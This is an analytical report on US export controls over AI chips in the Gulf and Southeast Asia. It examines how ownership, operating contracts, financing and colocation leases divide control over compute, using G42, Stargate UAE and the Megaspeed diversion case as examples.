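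G42's behaviour supports the argument about future supply. The company cut its business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023 and removed Huawei's equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. By February 2026 it had agreed to build a "common operating picture", a system meant to show US officials who is using its chips. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* observes that each step earned G42 only a temporary permission. This frustrated G42, but the method worked because a company with a permanent permission would have had less reason to make the next concession.

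TNW, citing Bloomberg, reports that by September 2026, after G42 had begun receiving chips, its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American investors so that it could keep buying chips after April 2027. Nobody had made a final decision, and G42 declined to comment. If the report is right, the company still faced American pressure after the first chips arrived.

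G42 has also tried to depend less on Nvidia by working with AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm. These suppliers are also American, so the US government has as much leverage over G42 as before. Nvidia remains the region's main supplier, and Hancock (2026) warned in November, in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, that turmoil over its chief executive could complicate the Gulf's plans.

G42's data centres in America also give the United States leverage over the company that does not depend on the supply of future chips. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that its subsidiary Core42 ran a 10-megawatt data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State. US courts can reach property there without the UAE's help, so a Gulf company that invests more in America has more to lose from a breach at home.

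### The case that leverage falls

Opponents reply that a threat to withhold chips is strongest before the first shipment. The United States cannot recall installed chips, which would keep working for years even if no new ones arrived. An owner that already has enough computing power for its purposes has less to fear from a cutoff.

The events so far do not really test this objection. Even if G42 has received all 35,000 chips from its first authorisation, that is less than 12% of the 300,000 it could expect under the reported framework, so it still wants most of them. Qatar would provide a better test in 2029 if Qai has all of its 100,000 chips by then and no new deal. Qai would still be somewhat dependent, because chips become obsolete. If it replaced them every five years, it would need about 20,000 a year to maintain its capacity. But an owner can put off replacing old chips for a year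 or two, while it cannot open a new data centre without chips. American leverage therefore probably declines as a building programme nears its end, but more slowly than critics fear.

The objection is stronger if it concerns American willingness to act rather than Gulf dependence. The United States eased its controls on the UAE in July 2026, when it wanted an ally against Iran, and had earlier linked licences to Emirati investment. A government that relaxes controls for reasons unrelated to security may also hesitate to tighten them after a breach. Cutting off G42 would offend a country that hosts American forces and has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Fining an American cloud company would do no comparable diplomatic damage.

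Democrats in Congress have also raised concerns about the Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon. Shortly before President Trump returned to office, a company linked to the sheikh bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, rejected the suggestion that the purchase had influenced the chip approvals, and TNW notes that no inquiry has found improper conduct.

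G42's history is the other reason for doubt. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee cite its chief executive's past business relationships with Huawei and other companies linked to the Chinese military. Helberg told Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had ended its ties with China.

### Finding a breach at a locally owned site

Threatening to withhold chips works only if the supplier's government can detect a breach. Sacks's rack count would not reveal remote users. Chinese customers may use up to 200 Blackwell Ultra chips without a licence, which would fill fewer than three of G42's 486 racks. A developer in Shanghai could exceed that limit by using five racks through a front company, and an inspector could still find every rack in place.

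A determined buyer can get past know-your-customer checks. Patel and colleagues give the example of Huawei, which obtained most of the processor parts for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC by ordering through another company, Sophgo. They also warn that anyone with physical access to a chip can make location software report the wrong place, so they recommend unannounced inspections.

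G42's common operating picture, which is still a pilot, is the most ambitious attempt to solve the problem. According to the UAE Embassy, which has an interest in praising the system, it uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster and continuously checks that only authorised users have access. If this works, American officials would learn more about G42's customers than they routinely learn about Amazon's. But cryptography can show only that an approved account ran a job, so someone still has to find out who controls the account.

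Helberg called the arrangement voluntary. That makes it easier for G42 to abandon, although doing so before April 2027 would be unwise. In April 2026, the State Department promised continued access to chips "with demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The department could make the system a condition of the next approval.

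### Who will rent the chips

Future breaches may depend as much on demand as on supervision. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. In *The Landlord Question*, Marks doubts that Western customers will want that much, because American AI developers have already committed to most of their training capacity elsewhere through 2027. Chinese developers are short of computing power, so they would be the natural customers for cheap Gulf capacity. Humain has said it will not build with Chinese technology, but Marks points out that this does not stop it from renting to Chinese companies. The November rule now prohibits such rentals above the threshold without a licence.

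Humain seems to have another customer for now. Of the 84 megawatts it announced in October, 50 are for an unnamed American company, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That is about 60% of the capacity, or about 16,000 chips. An American customer of that size makes Chinese business less attractive to Humain, and the customer has its own reasons to keep Humain in good standing with BIS. If the customer left, Humain would have to fill the space while paying for chips that lose value every month.

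An American cloud company could face the same temptation with an empty data centre, but it would risk penalties at home as well as its supply of chips. This is presumably why the July rule lets G42 keep its access by becoming a US company. The rule does not explain what that would take, but Bloomberg's report mentions an American majority shareholder or a new company in the United States. A genuine American majority could appoint the board, replace the engineers who hold the administrator rights and answer to US courts. If G42 only moved its headquarters to Delaware and kept the same managers in Abu Dhabi, it would come under more American law, but those managers would still decide each day who used the chips.

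## Joint ventures and jointly financed data centres

Shareholders, directors, contractors and lenders can each hold part of the power to decide who uses a company's chips, so an American investor who bought 51% of G42 would not automatically control who used its chips. In a joint venture, the partners divide this power deliberately. Typically, a local partner brings land, electricity and capital, a foreign partner brings chips, software and engineers, and both want a say in return.

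### How the partners divide control

Equity gives each partner a share of the profits and normally of the shareholder votes. The partners also sign a shareholders' agreement that allots board seats, and the board appoints the managers and approves the budget. The agreement usually lists some decisions that need every partner's consent, such as selling the chips or borrowing against them, so a partner with only 20% of the shares can hold a veto. The venture hires a company to run the machines under a separate operating contract, and that company gets the administrator rights.

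The partners also agree in advance on terms for exit and default. The remaining partners can often match any outside offer for a departing partner's shares. If a partner stops paying its share of the costs or breaks the agreement, the others can often buy it out at a discount.

Suppose a state fund owns 51% of a venture and an American cloud company owns 49%. (This split is familiar in the Gulf because the United Arab Emirates required 51% local ownership of most companies outside its free zones until 2021.) The fund contributes $510 million and the cloud company $490 million, and the venture fills a data centre with chips. The fund appoints three of the five directors. The cloud company gets a ten-year contract to operate the machines, and the venture needs the cloud company's consent to replace it as operator or to change the policy on customers.

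The fund then wants to move 2,000 chips from paying customers to a national university, and the board approves this by three votes to two. The cloud company says the customer policy has not changed, and does not open accounts for the university. The board cannot dismiss the cloud company without that company's consent, and the fund's staff have no passwords. The fund can sue, negotiate or wait for the contract to end. As a state body, it could also ask its government to intervene, but the venture might then lose its supply of new chips.

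The minority partner may also earn more than the majority partner. If the venture takes in $300 million a year and has $200 million of other costs, the cloud company's operating fee of 10% of revenue is $30 million. Of the remaining $70 million, the fund receives $35.7 million and the cloud company $34.3 million. The cloud company therefore receives $64.3 million in total, about 1.8 times as much as the fund, although it has to pay its engineers out of that.

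The fund lacks control because of the operating contract, not because it holds too few shares. If it could end the contract on 90 days' notice, its 51% stake would give it control within three months, provided it could find another operator and the old one handed over access.

### Ventures with no majority owner

Export officials cannot easily see operating contracts, so US rules rely mostly on where a company is headquartered and who owns it. A company can fall under the restrictions on Chinese firms if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster explains that a company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States can be exempt from the new country licences.

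The test works well when one company sits at the top of the ownership chain. If an American and a Chinese company each own half of a venture, there are two chains, and no ownership percentage is given for "ultimate parent" to determine which one counts. One could use the accounting definition, under which a parent is a company that controls another. A venture that neither partner controls alone would then have no parent, and only its own head office would matter. One could also treat both partners as parents.

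A cautious exporter would probably choose whichever reading is worse for the venture, counting the Chinese partner when checking for restrictions but not relying on the American partner for relief. Partners who want certainty can ask BIS for an advisory opinion or give one of them a clear majority stake. Even a majority stake may not settle the matter if the minority partner appoints most of the directors.

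### The affiliates rule

The Entity List identifies companies by name. Before September 2025, if a listed company owned 60% of a venture, the listing did not cover the venture unless BIS had named it too, although exporters were supposed to treat the shareholding as a warning sign. That month BIS issued a rule that automatically extended a listing to any company in which listed companies together owned 50% or more. The rule also counted indirect ownership, as US sanctions law does. If a listed company owned half of a holding company that owned half of a data centre, the rule covered the data centre, although the listed company's economic share was only a quarter.

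That November, BIS suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then continued the suspension from 9 November 2026 until 10 January 2027. On the day the extension took effect, China said it would suspend its own export controls on 16 American organisations for two more months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the American extension to the truce, and the fact that the two suspensions end at almost the same time supports that link.

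In early December, exporters had about a month before the rule could come back. They would be wise to ask joint ventures about their shareholders now, since partners can rarely reorganise a company in a few weeks. The suspension also makes more work for BIS, which must find and name each affiliate. This may be why it listed Megaspeed's related companies by name in November.

The following table applies both tests to some possible ventures in Malaysia.

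| Owners | Ultimate parent | Effect of the affiliates rule, if it returns |
|---|---|---|
| American company 60%, Malaysian company 40% | American | None |
| American company 50%, Malaysian company 50% | Unclear | None |
| Unlisted Chinese company 60%, Malaysian company 40% | Chinese | None |
| Two listed Chinese companies 25% each, Malaysian company 50% | Unclear, perhaps Malaysian | The listing extends to the venture |
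| Listed Chinese company 49%, Malaysian company 51% | Probably Malaysian | No automatic effect |

BIS should worry most about the last venture. With 49% of the shares and the operating contract, the listed company could decide day to day who used the chips, and neither ownership test would apply. BIS could still argue that a company running the machines is itself a party to the sale, which would then need a licence. But the exporter would have to see the operating contract to know who runs the machines.

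### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and the first part of the UAE–US AI Campus. G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and the network equipment maker Cisco announced it in May 2025. Their joint statement, SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025), describes a partnership but mentions no jointly owned company or shareholdings. On the public evidence, the partners have divided the work by contract, unlike the American Stargate project, which is a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank.

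| Role | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Building | G42, through its subsidiary Khazna | The terms of its contracts |
| Finance | G42 pays for the buildings | Who pays for the chips, and how much of the money is debt |
| Chips | Nvidia supplies GB300 systems | Who owns them |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | How the two divide the administrator rights |
| Buying the capacity | OpenAI is the expected user | The price, the length of its commitment and what happens to unused capacity |

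The largest gap is that the partners have not said who is paying for the chips and servers. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reports G42 as saying that it would fund the construction of the buildings. The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* shortens this to G42 funding the project, which is a much bigger claim. The whole cluster will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. At Pilz and Heim's 2023 figure of $5–10 million per megawatt, the buildings and their supporting equipment would account for only $5–10 billion of that. Construction costs have probably risen since, but most of the $30 billion must still be for chips and servers.

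*OpenAI Stargate UAE*, by the research group Epoch AI, puts the cost of the first 200 megawatts at $7.6 billion and the full gigawatt at $37.9 billion, somewhat above the Reuters figure. Epoch AI lists G42 as the "likely" owner of the chips, but ownership may well be split with Oracle. Oracle was among the first companies to get US licences for the UAE, and G42's 2025 authorisation was too small to fill the first two buildings. Epoch AI also writes that "G42 and/or Oracle" can apparently buy 100,000 chips a year.

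Whoever owns the chips at Stargate UAE could lose them in an attack, so an insurer would need to know who holds title to them, even if the public does not. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video that named the campus as a possible target and showed a map of its supposed location. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked during the war. The first phase is expected to go ahead with better protection, while officials would probably spread the campus's other four gigawatts around the country and may put some of it underground. G42 says that work is progressing as planned.

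It is clearer who will operate the data centres. When the two governments presented the campus, Lutnick said that American companies would run them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says that the computing is reserved for the largest American cloud companies and approved cloud providers. If G42 does own the chips in Stargate UAE, it has paid for machines that American companies run, much like the state fund in the example. It could cut the power to the building, but it could not choose the users.

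Emirati investors also put money into American AI. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology fund that G42 helped to found, has invested in OpenAI, according to Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans*. The agreement between the US and UAE governments also commits the UAE to invest a dollar in American AI infrastructure for every dollar it spends on data centres in its own region. These investments give the UAE a share of the profits and some access to American executives, but probably no say in who gets an account in Abu Dhabi.

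The rest of the campus may follow a different model. In September 2025 G42 was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) reported that Google and Microsoft were furthest along. If Google installed its own chips in a hall that Khazna had built, that part of the campus would be ordinary colocation.

### Microsoft's stake in G42

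In April 2024, Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. This is nearly the opposite of the arrangement at Stargate UAE, where American companies operate machines that G42 probably owns.

A single director can read the board papers, question the managers and warn colleagues that a deal would anger Washington, but cannot outvote the rest of the board. Directors also generally owe their duties to the company, so Smith could not simply pass G42's confidential customer information to the US government. The investment did not make G42 an American company under export law either, so its access to chips is still time-limited.

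Microsoft therefore relied on a second document, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. Despite its name, it is mainly a binding contract between Microsoft and G42. The two companies developed it with the American and Emirati governments and gave both governments assurances under it. G42 promised to follow US trade and security rules and standards for the responsible use of AI. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that if G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London.

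This gave the United States a promise that it could not have imposed on an Emirati company by itself, but left Microsoft to enforce it. Microsoft is awkwardly placed to do so because it owns shares in G42, sells it cloud services and has negotiated to buy computing from it, and a public dispute would hurt all three interests. The US government can still refuse further chips as a sanction, whether or not Microsoft is willing to sue its partner.

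Middle East AI News calls Microsoft's investment in G42 and its board seat "absolutely pivotal" to the later agreement between the two governments. That seems a fair description of the diplomacy, because Microsoft's presence gave American officials a company they knew inside G42 when they distrusted G42's history with China. The deal is weaker evidence that a board seat gives an investor control over chips, because the US government still required separate licences, reports and American operators afterwards.

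### The American AI Exports Program

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, that tried to make such combinations of companies easier to sell abroad. It told the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program and invite proposals from consortia that industry would lead. Each consortium has to offer a "full-stack" package, which includes:

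- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking;
- systems for preparing and labelling data;
- AI models;
- security measures for the models and the equipment;
- applications for particular uses, such as education, health care or farming.

Stargate UAE, announced two months earlier, already looked much like such a package, with Nvidia's chips, Oracle's cloud, Cisco's network and OpenAI's models. A country that buys everything together gets a working system sooner than one that assembles the parts. It also has more difficulty replacing any one supplier later, which is part of the programme's appeal to the United States.

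The order requires a consortium to name the countries it wants to sell to and to explain which companies will build, own and operate the data centres. American officials can therefore examine how control is divided before they support a project, and could prefer proposals in which an American company holds the administrator rights. The packages must still comply with the ordinary export rules, so the programme does not replace export licences.

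Selected projects can seek federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. This support could affect control as well as cost. If a US government bank lent money for a data centre in Kenya, the loan agreement could require the borrower to report its customers and keep an approved operator. The United States would then have a creditor's contractual rights in addition to its powers under export law, and could use those rights even if the borrower needed no more chips.

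### Companies that exist to own chips or buildings

Private lenders often lend to a special-purpose company, which investors set up only to own particular assets. The company uses the loans to buy chips or build a data centre, leases them to an AI company, and repays the debt from the rent. This arrangement means the AI company doesn't have to pay for everything upfront. It also protects the lenders, because the special-purpose company has no other business whose failure could bankrupt it and tie up the assets.

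Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI was raising $20 billion through a special-purpose company that would buy Nvidia chips for a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia was to invest up to $2 billion, which would make it a part-owner of the chips it had sold.

Under terms that Meta announced in October 2025, funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80% of the joint venture behind Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana, and Meta owns 20%. The venture spends about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, which Meta leases for an initial four years with options to extend. The terms do not include the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Hyperion among the sites whose computing power several parties will own jointly, but notes that it assigns ownership without strict legal criteria. Although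 Meta owns a minority of the venture, it has practical control of Hyperion because it manages the site and is the only tenant.

Lenders can influence who gets this kind of control. OpenAI's executives discussed turning the American Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* relays a report that OpenAI would have paid much more to borrow alone, and that lenders offered better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. The technology blogger M.G. Siegler quotes press reports that Oracle leases the site at Abilene, Texas, for 15 years and sub-leases it to OpenAI. JPMorgan provided most of the debt, through two loans totalling $9.6 billion. OpenAI is a sub-tenant at Abilene because the banks trusted Oracle's credit.

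### What a lender could do after a default

Foreign banks now finance chips in countries where US export rules have tightened. Tjaardstra (2026), in *Zankore lands $3.1bn syndicated loan for AI infrastructure buildout*, reports that five banks arranged a loan for a new company that is building a cloud of AI chips in Indonesia with Nvidia. The banks are Citi (United States), ING (Netherlands), Natixis (France), UOB (Singapore) and QNB (Qatar). Two months later, BIS began to require licences for chips sent to Indonesia or transferred within the country.

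If a special-purpose company in Jakarta stops repaying a loan of this kind, lenders with security over both the chips and the company's shares have several options.

1. They can leave the chips running and collect the rent directly from the tenant. The user and the use stay the same, so this should not normally need a new export licence.
2. They can sell the shares. The same company still owns the chips and nothing moves, but it may have a new ultimate parent. A Chinese buyer would bring it under the US restrictions on Chinese-owned companies.
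3. They can take the chips and sell them. For this they need access to the building, perhaps a court order, and technicians to remove the machines. They also need a US licence to transfer the chips to another company in Indonesia, unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for American companies.

That exclusion affects the price because the lenders might accept a lower offer from an American cloud company, which could buy the chips quickly, than from an Indonesian or Singaporean one, which would have to wait for BIS. If $1 billion worth of chips loses its value evenly over five years, a six-month delay costs $100 million.

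The lenders would not get the administrator passwords in any of these cases. If the tenant or an outside operator held them, it could keep the machines running, hand them over or shut them down, whatever the loan agreement required. Lenders often prepare for this with step-in rights, which let them take over the borrower's contracts or appoint another company to replace it. A replacement operator could be renting out the cluster again before a buyer for the loose chips got a licence. But if the new operator rented to Chinese companies above the November rule's threshold, it could need a licence itself, so the lenders would have to check its customers as carefully as its finances.

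## Colocation, where the chip owner rents space in another company's building

In colocation, the landlord owns the building but has no share in the tenant's chips. A lender that wanted to seize the chips in Jakarta would first have to get into the building, and the landlord may owe the lender nothing. McKinsey's *Colos* estimates that such landlords could build more than 70% of the data centre capacity that serves Asia-Pacific demand by 2030. In North America, the largest cloud companies increasingly build their own data centres.

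Colocation suits neoclouds. A young company that builds its own data centre has to find land, a grid connection and permits before it earns anything. If it instead rents a hall from a company that already has them, it can spend its money on chips and start selling computing much sooner.

### The contract, step by step

Terms vary, but a colocation deal typically runs like this:

1. The tenant reserves an amount of power. Landlords price their space in kilowatts or megawatts because power and cooling, not floor area, limit how many chips fit. A small tenant may take a cage, which is a fenced-off part of a shared hall, for a year or two. A large one may take a whole building for ten years or more, sometimes before the landlord has built it.
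2. The landlord prepares the hall. It supplies the power feeds, backup generators, cooling and guards, and usually reduces the rent if the power fails or the hall gets too hot.
3. The tenant ships its servers. The landlord's staff log the boxes at the loading dock, and the tenant's engineers or contractors install the machines.
4. The tenant names the people who may enter the cage. Guards check visitors against this list. The landlord normally keeps a key for fires, leaks and maintenance, but may have to give notice or let the tenant send an escort.
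5. The tenant pays rent for the power it reserved, plus a metered charge for the electricity it used.
6. The tenant removes its servers when the lease ends. Guards should let equipment out only with the tenant's written approval. If the tenant has not paid, the landlord can usually cut the power, and some contracts let it hold the servers.

Many landlords also sell a service called "remote hands", in which their technicians replace a cable or restart a server when the tenant asks. The technicians need physical access to the machines for this work, but not the passwords.

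Large tenants have more say over the design. According to McKinsey, the biggest cloud companies still set the technical standards and approve the equipment vendors, while landlords increasingly control access to the site and the order of the work.

### What the landlord can measure

The landlord's best information about the tenant's servers comes from the electricity meter. Nearly all the power that servers draw turns into heat, so the landlord can also check the meter against the load on its cooling plant. A meter for the whole hall is too coarse to track individual servers, since one with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, less than 0.06% of an 18-megawatt hall. A meter on each rack would show the drop if that server stopped, but someone would have to inspect the rack to find out whether the tenant had switched the server off or removed it.

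A landlord can guess at the type of work from the pattern of the load. Training a large model tends to keep a cluster busy day and night for weeks, while the load from a chatbot rises and falls with its users' daily routine. But the landlord can't easily tell whether those users are in Malaysia or China, because Johor and Beijing keep the same time.

The landlord also knows how many boxes arrived and who shipped them, and has camera footage and gate records of what left. It knows which telecoms companies have run cables to the cage. It normally cannot read the traffic on those cables or the tenant's logs, so it cannot tell what jobs the chips are running or for which customers.

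The landlord can also notice when machines are missing. If a tenant pays for 18 megawatts but draws only two for a year, most of the chips are idle, have been removed or never arrived. Late deliveries or a lost customer could be an innocent explanation, but the landlord would be right to ask the tenant about it.

### The six control questions in a rented hall

DayOne, the Singaporean landlord with the campus in Indonesia, leased 18 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia to Speedmatrix, according to The Business Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed Malaysian unit following US chip curbs* (2026). Speedmatrix is the Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud under US investigation.

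| Question | Colocation in general | Speedmatrix's hall at DayOne |
|---|---|---|
| Who has title to the chips? | The tenant, or the firm it leases them from | Probably Speedmatrix or its parent |
| Who can physically reach them? | The tenant's listed staff, the landlord's guards and technicians, and the host's officers | The same, with Malaysian officers |
| Who holds administrator rights? | The tenant or its contractor | Presumably Speedmatrix or its parent |
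| Who knows the end user? | The tenant | Megaspeed's group, which serves Chinese customers |
| Whose law binds each party? | The host's law binds landlord and tenant, and US export law follows the chips | Malaysian law at the site, Singaporean law for both head offices, US law for the chips and Chinese law for Chinese customers |
| Who can stop the service? | The tenant, one customer at a time; the landlord, by cutting the tenant's power | The same |

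The laws of four countries applied to one data hall, but the company that controlled physical access to it did not need to know who was using the machines.

### How Megaspeed grew

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026), a Reuters report based on company filings. Swiftdata, a Singaporean company founded in October 2023, wholly owns it. Both companies list the same two Singaporean citizens as their only officers. On paper, Megaspeed's ultimate parent was therefore in Singapore, and before November 2026 Megaspeed did not normally need a US licence to install Nvidia chips in Singapore or Malaysia.

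The company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million. It still lost $20 million after tax in 2024. It later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report.

Megaspeed's accounts leave it unclear who paid for its AI servers. Its cash flow statement for 2024 records only $844,555 in investing activities, very little for a company that was acquiring such servers. Leases, credit from suppliers or customers' deposits could have paid for the rest, and later reports point towards deposits. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) describes internal records, which Reuters reviewed, of dealings with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean unit of the Chinese technology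 company Alibaba. The dealings include billions of dollars in refundable deposits, as well as agreements for Blackwell systems and computing capacity through 2028. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts the deposits at $3.6 billion. The records also show an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier with links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

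AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts the total at $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. According to The Straits Times, this figure covers contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions in 2024 and 2025, so the same servers could be counted more than once. It does not measure how many chips Megaspeed received.

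If the records are accurate, an Alibaba company provided much of the money and reserved computing capacity years in advance. That would weaken any claim that the chips were not "for" a Chinese company under the 2023 rule. No court or agency has announced a finding on this.

The DayOne hall could have held only part of this business. Landlords usually quote the power available to the tenant's equipment, so 18 megawatts could run about 14,000 H100s (18,000 kW ÷ 10.2 kW per server × 8 chips per server), or roughly 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Stargate UAE, a fully equipped site of this size would cost about $0.7 billion, far less than $3 billion. But Megaspeed also rented from other landlords, and its assets may have included more than chips. DayOne could check whether its own hall was full. Checking that all of Megaspeed's chips were in its halls also required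 the purchase records, which Megaspeed and its suppliers held.

### Allegations, findings and denials

The central allegation is that Megaspeed bought Nvidia processors supposedly for its Southeast Asian data centres, then routed them to Chinese customers. The United States is investigating this as a possible crime. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November.

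The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). If so, Alibaba used the chips remotely rather than having them sent to China. YTL Power denies helping China obtain the chips and says it complies with Malaysian law and US trade controls, according to SoyaCincau's *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs* (2026). Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Her link to the site is not evidence that Megaspeed supplied the chips.

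Official findings are much narrower. Singapore's police did not charge Huang, but warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. Malaysia has not announced a result from its review of whether chips left the country. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at the request of the United States and found unused racks but no Nvidia chips, according to a headline accompanying ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026). Empty racks are suspicious if a company has reported chips there, but an unfinished project could also have them.

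On 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, Speedmatrix, Apex and three other companies on the Entity List. Hürriyet Daily News quotes the reason as "acting contrary to the national security or foreign policy interests of the United States". To list a company, BIS needs reasonable cause based on specific facts, but does not have to prove a crime.

Megaspeed calls its business "legitimate and lawful". It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). It has also said it is looking into whether it complied with export controls, which is more cautious than a flat denial. The census could help settle that question if the law firm compares installed chips with purchase records and shows the result to an outside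 authority.

### Who acted, and when

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| 2024 | BIS's parent department, Commerce, opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore's police begin their own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list; BIS agents and Singaporean officials check the company in Singapore |
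| October 2025 | Singapore's police confirm publicly that they are investigating |
| February 2026 | Bridge Data Centres, another landlord, removes Megaspeed from its Malaysian sites |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed and six other companies |
| 24 November 2026 | Malaysia announces its advice against hosting them; DayOne starts telling its lenders that it will end the lease |

The American dates come from the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The two departments say they don't typically comment on open investigations, and made an exception in November after the case had become a scandal. Press reports of a relationship between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Alice Huang, who are not related, had led Jensen Huang to resign briefly.

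Nvidia could have asked more questions at the start, since it approved Megaspeed within days even though the company had almost no record. By June 2025 Nvidia was worried enough to stop selling to it. That didn't affect the chips Megaspeed already had, and a landlord could easily have missed the decision. In November 2026, AsiaOne found that Megaspeed's website still described the company as an Nvidia Cloud Partner. If Nvidia told landlords when it cut off one of their tenants, the landlords could at least start asking questions, although Nvidia would need to be careful not to defame the customer.

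The US government knew more than anyone else but took the longest to act in public, with 17 months between the inspection and the listing. Prosecutors may have had good reason not to alert the company or expose their evidence, but during that time Megaspeed was not on any American list of companies for landlords to turn away.

A landlord that checked Megaspeed's entry in the company register would have seen very rapid growth and a new holding company with two officers, but might not have learned who was in charge. According to press accounts, Alice Huang left her post in November 2023, yet US agents interviewed her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left that August. Singapore's government has described her as one of the company's key controllers, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

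The police investigation had been publicly reported by October 2025. Bridge acted four months later, while DayOne kept its tenant for another nine months, until the listing. DayOne did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment, and it may not have had a contractual right to end the lease earlier. No public evidence shows that it knew of any breach. Still, Bridge's decision shows that a landlord could act before the Entity List listing.

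### Renting computing and moving chips

People suspect Megaspeed of renting computing in Malaysia to a Chinese company, which was largely lawful before 19 November 2026, and of sending restricted chips to China without a licence, which was illegal. Much of the public discussion confuses the two, but a company could have done the first on a huge scale without ever doing the second.

They also call for different checks. To find out whether chips have left, an inspector compares serial numbers in the hall with purchase papers, customs declarations and the landlord's gate records. A landlord can be very useful for this check. To find out whether a Chinese company is renting too much computing, the inspector needs the tenant's customer accounts and records of who owns each customer and how much computing it uses, none of which the landlord has.

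Suppose Speedmatrix had 9,000 Blackwell Ultra chips at DayOne and rented them all to a Chinese developer. An equipment count would find every chip in place, and a location check would confirm that the hall was in Malaysia. But the developer would be using 45 times the 200 chips the November rule now allows without a licence. If every customer were Malaysian but 500 chips were missing, even perfect customer checks would not reveal the loss.

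### What landlords do now

Landlords have started to examine tenants more closely since the November rule, Bloomberg reports. Their leases are rarely public, so it is hard to say how far this goes. Four kinds of check are available to them:

- Before signing, a landlord can screen the tenant, its owners and its directors against the Entity List. It should repeat the check throughout the lease, because BIS can list a tenant at any time.
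- In the lease, it can require the tenant to follow export law, report changes of ownership and put the same duties on anyone to whom it sublets. It can also reserve the right to suspend service or end the lease if a government lists the tenant.
- It can ask for an outside audit of the tenant's customer checks, with the auditor reporting only whether the tenant passed. This way the landlord does not need to see the customers' names.
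- It can count the equipment and compare the result with its records of what came in and went out.

If DayOne's 18 megawatts all went to H100 servers, the hall would hold about 1,765 of them, and one person checking a serial number each minute could count them in about 29 hours. The serial number on the outside of a server doesn't prove which chips are inside, so a careful auditor would also open a sample or compare the count with readings from Nvidia's monitoring software.

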